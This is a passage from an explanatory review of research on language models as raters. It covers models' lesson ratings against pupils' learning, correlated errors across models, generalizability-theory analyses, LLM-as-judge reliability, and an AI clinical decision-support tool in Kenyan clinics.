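Neither the weighted averages nor the unanimous ratings matched learning better than single models' ratings did, and both often matched it worse. For remediation of errors, the median tau with learning fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for the weighted averages. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order would have fallen from about 42% to 36%. For behaviour management, the unanimous ratings had taus below −0.2, while those of single models were more spread out.

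Hardy and Kim conclude that knowing about teaching, as the benchmark measures it, does not help a model recognise good teaching in a real classroom. The weighted average is a weak test of this, because leading models' benchmark scores tend to be close together. If three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on the benchmark and rate a lesson 1, 2 and 3, the weighted average rating is 1.96 and the plain average is 2. So the change from −0.15 to −0.28 probably comes more from averaging than from the weights, and a comparison with a plain average would show whether it does.

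The unanimous version includes only the lessons that all three models rated the same. On those lessons the combined rating equals each model's own rating, so any difference from the single-model results must come from the choice of lessons. The finding is therefore that the models' ratings have a worse relationship with learning on the lessons where the models agree. This matters because people usually take agreement as a reason for confidence.

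### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose each of K models makes an error with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the average error has K terms of size s² and K(K − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by K²:

variance of the average = s² (r + (1 − r)/K)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and averaging sixteen models cuts the variance to s²/16, or 0.0625s². If r is 0.6, the variance is s²(0.6 + 0.4/16), or 0.625s², which is ten times as much. The typical size of the error falls by 75% in the first case but only about 21% in the second. Adding more models in the second case hardly helps, since the variance can't fall below 0.6s².

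Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. If every model rates smooth lecturing half a point too high, the average rating from a thousand models will also be half a point too high.

This shows why averaging helps so little, but averaging made the classroom results worse, probably because it removes what is peculiar to each model and leaves what the models have in common. If the common part is negatively correlated with learning, the peculiarities weakened that correlation in each model's ratings, and averaging strengthens it again. The same formula applies to the ratings themselves. If any two models' ratings correlate at r, and each model's ratings have the same correlation with learning, then averaging K of them divides that correlation by √(r + (1 − r)/K). With r at 0.6 and sixteen models, the divisor is 0.79, and a tau of −0.15 becomes about −0.19 (after conversion to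 an ordinary correlation and back).

The study found −0.28, a much larger change. For this mechanism to produce that result with sixteen models, their ratings would have to correlate at only about 0.25, which seems unlikely given how similar the models are. Ties may explain some of the difference. Remediation has only three possible scores, so a single model gives many lessons the same rating, but averaging the ratings of several models can separate those lessons.

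### Correlated errors on other tasks

Other researchers have found the same kind of dependence on tasks with clearer right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and a hundred people had already labelled each pair. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

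effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

The effective number of independent models is the reciprocal of the variance formula. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. Sixteen models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different developers did little to help, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the majority's score by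 only 0.2 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike and lowered the majority's score to 69.2%.

Even so, combining the models helped somewhat there. The nine models averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the vote beat a typical one by more than four points. Correlated errors make a vote less useful but not harmful, as long as the tendencies the models share mostly lead to the right answer. In the classroom study, those shared tendencies seem to have led to wrong answers.

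Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed somewhat more often, but most of the agreement above chance remained between models that shared neither. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because good models will all give the same "wrong" answer when the official one is mistaken.

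The same paper includes a task closer to rating lessons, in which 20 models judged how well a CV suited a job. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. That is close to the 0.6 in the example above, but it probably overstates how much the models' own errors have in common, because if the person who rated a CV was too harsh, every model will seem too generous. Noise in value-added has the same effect in the classroom study.

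*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction. The comparison with people is also only rough unless they answered similar questions.

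These results also matter when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Is shared pretraining the cause?

Hardy and Kim suggest that the models are alike because they learned from much the same internet text, which contains almost no real classroom talk. This is plausible, but the study did not vary pretraining. Testing this directly would require training otherwise identical models on different collections of text, ideally some with classroom transcripts, and checking whether their ratings diverged.

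Shared post-training would produce much the same pattern. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people like. The paper calls its models "generative pre-trained base models", but widely used ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have also been post-trained. If developers everywhere reward text that is clear, polite and encouraging, their models may rate teachers who talk that way more highly. Rating the same lessons with a model from before and after post-training would help to separate the two explanations. This experiment is feasible because developers of some open models publish both versions.

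Another possibility is that the transcripts leave out evidence the ratings depend on. *I code or AI code* (2026), a comparison of AI and human ratings in early childhood classrooms, predicted close agreement on how teachers use language for instruction, but not on emotional support or classroom organisation, because a transcript may show only part of them. *Automated Assessment of Encouragement and Warmth in Classrooms Leveraging Multimodal Emotional Features* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's ratings of classroom climate from 100 transcript segments had a correlation of 0.04 with human scores, and proposes adding other kinds of evidence to the text.

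Behaviour management has the most negative figure in the table, which fits this explanation because it depends heavily on what an observer can see. But missing evidence should normally pull a correlation towards zero. For it to turn negative, the remaining evidence must be misleading. Perhaps a teacher with a difficult class says a lot about behaviour, and a model scores this as good management. No one has tested this, and it would not explain the figure of −0.181 for precision of language, where most of the evidence is in the words.

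Part of the effect for unanimous ratings may come from which lessons the models agree on. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that high scores are extremely rare in these data, and Hardy observes that models, like people, tend to favour one rating. Suppose three models agree on 100 lessons, giving 90 of them a 2 and the other ten a 3. Only 900 of the 4,950 pairs are then untied, and all of those include one of the ten lessons rated 3. If a few of those ten classes happened to learn little, tau could be strongly negative. Unanimous lessons may also be the most clear-cut ones, which would strengthen any existing relation, positive or negative. Calculating the experts' tau with learning on the same lessons would show whether the problem lies with the models or with the selection.

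Bias in value-added could also make some of these figures negative. However, the experts' figures for lessons from the same project were slightly positive, so the bias would have to affect the models' ratings more than the experts'.

Small models trained for the purpose give better evidence about the transcripts. Hardy built encoders, which turn text into numbers instead of generating text. They take ready-made numerical representations of each sentence and learn from the NCTE lessons to predict the experts' scores. On remediation of errors, the encoders' scores had a correlation of 0.46 with a human rater's, compared with 0.32 between two human raters and 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hardy warns that some of the encoders' correlations look spurious. On teachers' explanations, for example, the encoders seem to have learned speech patterns that go with high scores without measuring the explanations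 themselves.

In the later *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy compared ratings from such encoders with value-added. Across all 25 items together, the association was about 0.24 to 0.36, and stronger for encoders that agreed more with the human raters. These figures are not comparable with the taus for single items, because they come from canonical correlation, which weights the items to make the association as strong as possible and so cannot give a negative result. With 25 items and about 300 teachers, even meaningless ratings would give a figure of very roughly 0.2. Chance does not so easily explain why the association grew with agreement. But the pattern did not hold item by item, and further training sometimes brought an encoder closer to the raters on an item while weakening its relation with learning.

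Research on other lessons also suggests that transcripts contain some information about teachers' value-added. In *Measuring Teaching Practices at Scale*, Liu and Cohen (2021) used automated text measures to analyse nearly 1,000 transcripts of English lessons from the same school grades, and found that a teacher-centred style consistently predicted lower value-added. If general-purpose models rate that style highly, perhaps because it reads as clear and well organised, they would tend to give higher ratings to teachers with lower value-added.

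The encoders also narrow down the pretraining explanation. Their sentence representations, too, come from models pretrained on large amounts of general text, and Hardy left those representations unchanged, so general pretraining evidently does not destroy the information that a rater needs. A general-purpose model may instead rely on what it had already learned about good teaching when a prompt describes an item in only a few sentences, while the encoders learned from thousands of rated examples. If so, training on such examples should help a general-purpose model more than a better prompt would.

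Combining raters can also work when one of them adds something different. Hardy estimates that adding GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings to a school administrator's would make the result less reliable. But for some items, an administrator who watched two lessons with help from a group of encoders could match the reliability of two administrators watching five lessons each, with 80% less human time. This estimate doesn't address whether the ratings would be related to learning.

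As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the comparison between models' ratings and pupils' learning using models released this year. Recent work with newer models has measured agreement instead. *EduBehaviors* (2026), for example, uses Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to label what teachers do in classroom talk, and reports how closely the labels match. A rerun would be fairly cheap, because the transcripts, prompts and earlier models' ratings are all public. Newer models may well apply the rubric better, but in Hardy and Kim's study, the ratings of models that agreed more with experts were no better related to pupils' learning, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models will make mistakes that are more alike.

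## How much of the error a better model or prompt could remove

Hardy and Kim conclude that a school that finds a model's lesson ratings unhelpful is unlikely to improve them much by trying another model or rewording the prompt. According to their abstract, the choice of model or prompting strategy "only reliably accounts for 15% of all measured misalignment error". However, applying a definition from the paper's appendix to the same results gives about 80%. Both figures come from generalizability theory, a method for identifying the sources of variation in a set of scores.

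### Facets, crossing and variance components

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. A facet is any condition of a measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the prompt or the day. The Measures of Effective Teaching Project used the theory to divide the variation in CLASS scores among teachers, lessons, raters and a remainder. In a fully crossed design, every level of each facet occurs with every level of the others, so in the classroom study each model rates each lesson on each item with each prompt.

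Crossing lets researchers separate main effects from interactions. Suppose models A and B each rate two lessons. If A's error is 1 on both lessons and B's is 3 on both, all the variation comes from the model, and a school should use A. Suppose instead that A's error is 1 on the first lesson and 3 on the second, while B's is 3 and then 1. The models have the same average error, and so do the lessons, so all the variation is an interaction between model and lesson. A school could still get an error of 1 every time, but only if it knew in advance which model suited which lesson.

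A variance component is the variance of one kind of effect, such as the differences between models' average errors. Researchers usually treat the levels of a facet, such as the individual models tested, as a random sample, so a component estimated from sixteen models describes similar models in general. Estimates from a few levels are very uncertain.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, shows that agreement between repeated runs can overstate the reliability of a model's ratings. In its example, three models rated 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Repeated ratings from the same model with the same wording agreed at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 once the calculation counted differences between models and wordings as error. A model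 may rate a particular request unusually high or low in every run, so repeating the run can't reveal the error. Five runs of one model with one wording raised reliability only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

### The error and its fifteen parts

Hardy and Kim define the error of one rating as

e = (X − Y)²

The error is the squared difference between X, the model's standardised rating of a lesson segment on one item, and Y, the value-added of the teacher who taught it. If the rating is 0.5 above average and the value-added is 0.1 below, the difference is 0.6 and the error is 0.36. A rating 0.6 too low would have the same error.

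They then model each error as an average plus effects for the lesson (c), the item (i), the model (m), the prompt (p) and their combinations:

e_cimp = μ + ν_c + ν_i + ν_m + ν_p + ν_ci + ν_cm + ν_cp + ν_im + ν_ip + ν_mp + ν_cim + ν_cip + ν_cmp + ν_imp + ε_cimp

Here μ is the average error over the whole study. Each ν is a random effect with mean zero and its own variance. For example, ν_m is the amount by which one model's average error differs from μ, and ν_cim is the error one model makes on one item in one lesson beyond what the simpler effects predict. Since each combination of lesson, item, model and prompt occurs only once, the analysis can't distinguish a four-way interaction from noise, and ε contains both. A component's share is its variance divided by the sum of all fifteen variances.

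The table gives the median estimate of each share. It omits the model-by-lesson and prompt-by-lesson interactions, which both round to zero. The last two columns show which components seem to make up the 15% and which are included in the appendix's larger figure.

| Component | Share | In the 15% | In the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Model × prompt | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
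| Model × item | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt × item | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Model × prompt × item | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| Prompt × item × lesson | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Model × prompt × lesson | 0.14 | No | Yes |
| Model × item × lesson | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| Remainder | 0.24 | No | Yes |
| Item | 0.08 | No | No |
| Lesson | 0.02 | No | No |
| Item × lesson | 0.04 | No | No |

The shares in the table add up to 0.91 because they are medians of skewed distributions, which need not add up to 1. The paper also reports the means, which do add up to 1. On either measure, most of the variation is in three components that depend on the particular lesson: model by item by lesson, model by prompt by lesson, and the remainder.

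### Fifteen per cent or eighty

Hardy and Kim do not list the components behind their 15%, but the main effects and two-way interactions involving the model or prompt add up to exactly that (0.07 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01). Including the three-way interaction of model, prompt and item would bring the total to 0.18. It belongs in the total as much as the others do, since a school could choose the best model and prompt for each item once and then use them in every lesson.

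So the 15% describes what a fixed choice of model and prompt can affect. The word "reliably" is harder to defend. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18 for the model's share and from 0 to 0.58 for the prompt's. With only three prompts, the data can't rule out that prompts account for more than half of the variation. Prompting may be brittle, as Hardy and Kim infer from the wide interval, meaning that an occasional prompt can add a lot of error. But any facet with three levels would have a wide interval.

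The appendix defines the upper limit on what developers can control as the combined share of every component that involves the model or the prompt. The medians of these components add up to 0.77 out of 0.91, or about 85%, and the means give 80%. The paper reports neither figure. It states instead that "at most" 56.4% (±10.2 points) of the variance involves the model or prompt, and concludes that roughly half is outside a developer's control.

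That 56.4% comes from a different analysis, which keeps the direction of each error and adds three items that the main study left out. The added items account for nearly all of the difference. When Hardy and Kim kept the direction but used only the original four items, the ceiling was still about 79%, based on the means. With seven items, the item's own share of the variation rose from 0.03 to 0.29, which left less for everything else. For the original four items, only about a fifth of the variation is clearly outside a developer's control.

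To reach the ceiling of removing 80% of the variation, a developer would have to choose the right model and prompt separately for every item in every lesson. Sixteen models and three prompts make 48 combinations, and for any given lesson one of them will have come closest to the teacher's value-added. But identifying it takes the pupils' test results, and a school that has those no longer needs the rating as a substitute. Choosing in advance would require some feature of the transcript that predicts which combination will do well, including in new classrooms. Part of the pattern would certainly not carry over, because if a teacher had a lucky year, the models that happened to rate that teacher highly will look accurate for reasons unrelated to the lesson.

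Hardy and Kim's practical advice is therefore better supported than their number. Nobody has shown how to exploit the lesson-specific part, and trying a few prompts on a few lessons is a poor way to find out, since the prompt that scores best on those lessons may do poorly on others.

### What a share of the variation leaves out

The shares describe variation in the error and exclude the average error, μ. If every model had an error of 2 on every lesson, there would be no variation to divide into shares, even though the ratings would be bad and a better model could improve all of them. A share of 15% is therefore not 15% "of all measured misalignment error", and we can't use it to predict what a model unlike these sixteen would do.

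Even within the study, models can differ greatly in average error when the choice of model explains only a small share of the variance in error. As a rough illustration, suppose the errors are distributed like the square of a normal variable, so their standard deviation is 1.41 times their mean. With a share of 0.07, the models' average errors would have a standard deviation of √0.07 × 1.41, or about 0.37, times the overall mean. The best of sixteen models would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations below the average, so its error would be only about a third of the overall mean.

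Such a model would not necessarily be a better judge of lessons. A model can also lower its squared error by keeping its ratings close to the average. If it gave every lesson an average rating, its error would be Y², which is lower on average than the error of a model whose ratings varied but were unrelated to learning. But identical ratings would be useless for telling lessons apart. Kendall's tau, which the study uses for its main results, doesn't have this weakness.

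The lesson's share of 0.02 suggests another problem. When a teacher's value-added is unusually high or low, the squared difference tends to be large whatever the model's rating. If ratings and value-added were unrelated, normally distributed and equally spread out, this alone would account for a quarter of the variation. A share of 0.02 is about what we would expect if value-added had only 40% of the ratings' spread. Hardy and Kim say they divided by two standard deviations to bring the scales closer together, but they may have left value-added in its original units, in which it varies little. If so, roughly three-quarters of the variation in "error" would reflect how far a rating was from average, regardless of what the pupils learned. Hardy and Kim do report that their findings are robust to the type of standardisation.

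### The decision study

A decision study uses the estimated components to predict how reliable a measurement would be with more or fewer models and prompts. Hardy and Kim use one to ask how well they have measured the error that models share on a given item in a given lesson. This shared error is the item-by-lesson component, with a share of 0.04. Three components obscure it, and averaging over models and prompts shrinks them:

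reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19/M + 0.02/P + 0.24/(M × P))

M is the number of models and P is the number of prompts. Going from one model and one prompt to sixteen models and three prompts lowers the denominator from 0.49 to about 0.064 and raises the reliability from 0.08 to 0.63.

| Models | Prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.46 |
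| 16 | 3 | 0.63 |

Working from the full distributions instead of rounded medians, Hardy and Kim report a reliability of 0.66 for the last design and compare it with a benchmark of 0.65 from earlier research on people observing lessons. They say that modest numbers of models and prompts are enough, but in the table four models with three prompts reach only 0.35. With a single model, no number of prompts could raise the reliability above 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 0.17.

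A reliability of 0.66 means that another sixteen models and three prompts of the same kind would have large errors on mostly the same lessons and items. It does not measure how accurate the ratings are. If it were 1, the models' shared error would be perfectly predictable, but the ratings could still be useless. Hardy and Kim also acknowledge that they cannot separate the shared error from errors in value-added, which are the same for every model.

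Kishore's tutorial demonstrates the same point with simulated models that had a built-in preference for longer answers. Averaged over four wordings and three models, their ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters. By the usual standards, the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Yet for each standard deviation of additional length, the models gave 0.23 points more than the human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Because all the models shared this preference, it made their ratings look more reliable. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of the answers.

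### Keeping the direction of the error

Hardy and Kim repeat the analysis with a signed error, |X − Y| × (X − Y), to test whether models err in the same direction. The error is positive when the rating is higher than the value-added and negative when it is lower. With this measure, the item-by-lesson share rises from 0.04 to 0.12. By the same formula, reliability also rises, to about 0.24 with one model and one prompt and to 0.84 with sixteen models and three prompts. The models' errors are therefore more alike in direction than in size.

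Hardy and Kim see this as a sign that the models share an undesirable idea of good teaching, but the figure alone doesn't establish that. A teacher's value-added is the same whichever item the model is rating, so any real difference between, say, a lesson's behaviour management and its dialogue will count as signed error. Models that correctly recognised such differences would share this "error" too. The negative taus are the evidence that the shared judgment is bad.

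The paper's comparison with human raters depends on whether error is signed. When Hardy and Kim ran a similar analysis on the experts' ratings, the item accounted for 33.8% of the variation in squared error and the item-by-lesson interaction for 25.2%, or 59% together. Differences between raters in their average error accounted for none of it, raters' particular reactions to lessons and items for 17%, and the remainder for 24%. For the models, the paper gives the combined share of item and item-by-lesson as 15%, which is unrelated to the 15% in the abstract. This figure matches the signed analysis, whereas the experts' 59% is for unsigned error. The combined share is 12% for models and 59% for experts when both are unsigned, and 15% and 77% when both are signed.

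Hardy and Kim argue that competent raters should show this pattern, because some aspects of teaching matter more for test results than others. The distribution of scores may also explain part of it. Most segments get the lowest score for remediation and, once the scale is reversed, the highest for precision of language. If the researchers standardised all the items together, remediation ratings would usually fall below value-added and language ratings above it. This would produce a large item share even if the raters couldn't tell a good lesson from a bad one.

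The parts that involve the rater are a more useful comparison. Together with the remainder, they account for 41% of the variation in the experts' error, while the parts that involve the model or prompt account for about 80% of the variation in the models' error. The choice of trained observer matters less than the choice of model and prompt. This comparison is loose, because the two analyses have different facets and each share is a fraction of a different total.

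### Language models as raters elsewhere

Several studies in 2026 applied statistics designed for human raters to models that mark essays, label comments or judge other models' answers. Many of them use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is. For a rating scale with ordered scores, it assumes

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − d − s − t_k

P_k is the probability of a score of k, q is the quality of the work, d is the difficulty of the item, s is the severity of the rater, and t_k is the height of the step from one score to the next. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. A rater one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give it the 4 only 27% of the time (odds of 1 to 2.7). Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary in general, while a Rasch model estimates each rater's severity, which an analyst can then correct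 for.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that models differed widely in how harshly they marked, and that the usual statistics did not reveal this. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but one Llama model gave 30 points more than the human markers on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a gap of 219 points. On English essays, the models' average marks spanned between 15% and 33% of the scale, whereas two trained people differed by about 1%.

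In the Brazilian data, differences in how severely models marked accounted for 16.7% of the variation in marks, and differences in how they marked particular essays for 14.3%. Variation between repeated markings by the same model accounted for 7.8%. Averaging repeated marks made them more consistent, but on most of the English essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained marker's. Changing the model version had a larger effect than repeating the marking. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered marks on the same essays by 133 points, so a school that updated its model between two year groups might have concluded that its pupils were getting worse.

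Severity is easier to fix than lesson-specific error. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to correct each model's average, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed when humans marked them but failed when the strictest of the cheaper models did. The correction cut this share to 10%, but another 16% now passed with the model and failed with the humans. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which adding a constant to every mark can't fix.

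Sunkavalli also tested for the halo effect. A planned comparison suggested that models showed more of it than trained people did, but a later check on the same essays and traits found no convincing evidence that they did. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect among the cheaper models. The prompts in the classroom study already asked for one item at a time, but the models' ratings of different items still rose and fell together.

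A single correction for severity won't work if a model is strict on some questions and lenient on others. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, for which thousands of people had already set the scale. All nine models saw signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person. Yet compared with their own general tendency, they were quicker to call a comment hate speech and mostly slower to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely with one another (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that agreement would not have revealed that their answers didn't follow the intended order, because the step to a stronger answer sometimes took a less hateful comment than the step before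 it.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked at individual cases, where most of the variation in the classroom study lies. They compared 17 fairly small open models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They used a Rasch model to predict each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the aspect being judged, then measured the gap between the actual and predicted ratings. The models' estimates of quality correlated with people's at 0.37, but the sizes of the gaps correlated at only 0.15. With only the larger models and expert raters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was just 0.09 for the gaps. Closer agreement on quality therefore did not mean that the models' ratings were hard to predict on the same summaries as people's.

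Cong and colleagues also found that features such as the length and wording of the texts partly predict which summaries are easy for people to judge but hard for models. Someone would need a rule like this to exploit lesson-specific variation, for instance by sending the hard cases to a person. But the target here is other people's ratings, which are available immediately. Learning such a rule from pupils' test results would take far more classrooms than the NCTE study has.

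When a model judges other models, adding more test questions doesn't solve the problem either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine models gave to the answers of other systems. Different judges favour different systems, and a single judge's preferences stay the same however many questions it marks. As the number of questions grows, reliability therefore approaches a limit:

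highest reliability with one judge = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six most recent ones. With 30 questions, adding a second judge helped more than adding any number of questions could on three of the four question sets. Asking judges to compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately had an even larger effect, raising the limit to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

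In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned an exact copy of an earlier response, because the service used to send them had been storing answers. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

Reliability figures also depend on what the judge is marking. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for a fully correct set of verdicts. The model got fewer than 5% of its verdicts wrong, and the low coefficient came mainly from the answers and checklists. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

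*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects true differences, and treats a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that this share also falls when the samples are similar in quality, however good the judge is. The classroom study's 0.66 has the same limitation, because the same sixteen models and three prompts would produce a lower figure on lessons where the models' shared error varied less.

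## An assistant for clinicians in Kenya: better decisions, no measured change in patients' outcomes

Clinicians in Nairobi use AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes while they see a patient. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics, built it into its electronic medical records using GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Clinicians act on the tool's output, whereas nobody acted on the models' ratings in the classroom study, so that study could only show whether the ratings agreed with pupils' learning. AI Consult has results at all three levels: a benchmark score for the model, physicians' ratings of the clinicians' decisions, and a randomised trial of what happened to the patients.

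### GPT-4o on HealthBench

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for judging a reply, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria the reply meets.

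score = points from all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a conversation has two criteria worth 7 and 5 points, and a third worth −8 points for dangerous advice. A reply that meets only the first criterion scores 7/12, or 58%. If it also contains the dangerous advice, it scores −1/12, or −8%.

Agnoli and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples. It agreed with physicians (0.707, where 1 is perfect) slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.681). But graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B as the grader and gave one OpenAI model 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 more on the hardest conversations. Scores also depend on how the criteria are worded. In a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, Dixit and Hosseini's *Are We Grading Properly?*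 (2026) split criteria that combined several requirements, which lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points without changing their order.

These effects are too small to explain the gap between GPT-4o and its successors. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32 on HealthBench, while o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.60. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.0% on the hard subset and o3 scored 31.6%. Yet the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat earlier specialised medical models on tests of medical knowledge.

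A buyer could therefore have rated GPT-4o excellent or poor depending on the benchmark, and neither kind of test resembles AI Consult's task. HealthBench scores replies in a chat, whereas AI Consult has to detect whether anything in a clinician's unfinished notes justifies an interruption.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The current version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

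In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. The headline total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's table adds up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped, since the table lists 20,589 visits with the tool and OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859.

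Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. There were 108 of these physicians, and they used a scale of 1 to 5, with a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main study period began after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. In that period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%), 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than clinicians without it.

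The paper reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a fall of 7.2 percentage points in the error rate. Since this was a 12.7% relative reduction, clinicians must have made treatment errors in about 56.6% of visits without the tool and 49.4% with it. The same calculation for diagnostic errors gives 34.5% and 29.0%. By the raters' standards, errors were very common in both groups.

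OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and seventeen of the eighteen authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating reduce the room for bias from these ties. A bigger concern is that the physicians judged each visit from its written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping, especially in history-taking, where the effect was largest.

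Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller. Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with GPT-4.1. On some measures it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, but its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model.

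Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

The trial that followed was designed to measure patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed results for 9,347. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

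Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included death, unplanned emergency care and returning with unresolved symptoms, as well as mistakes such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

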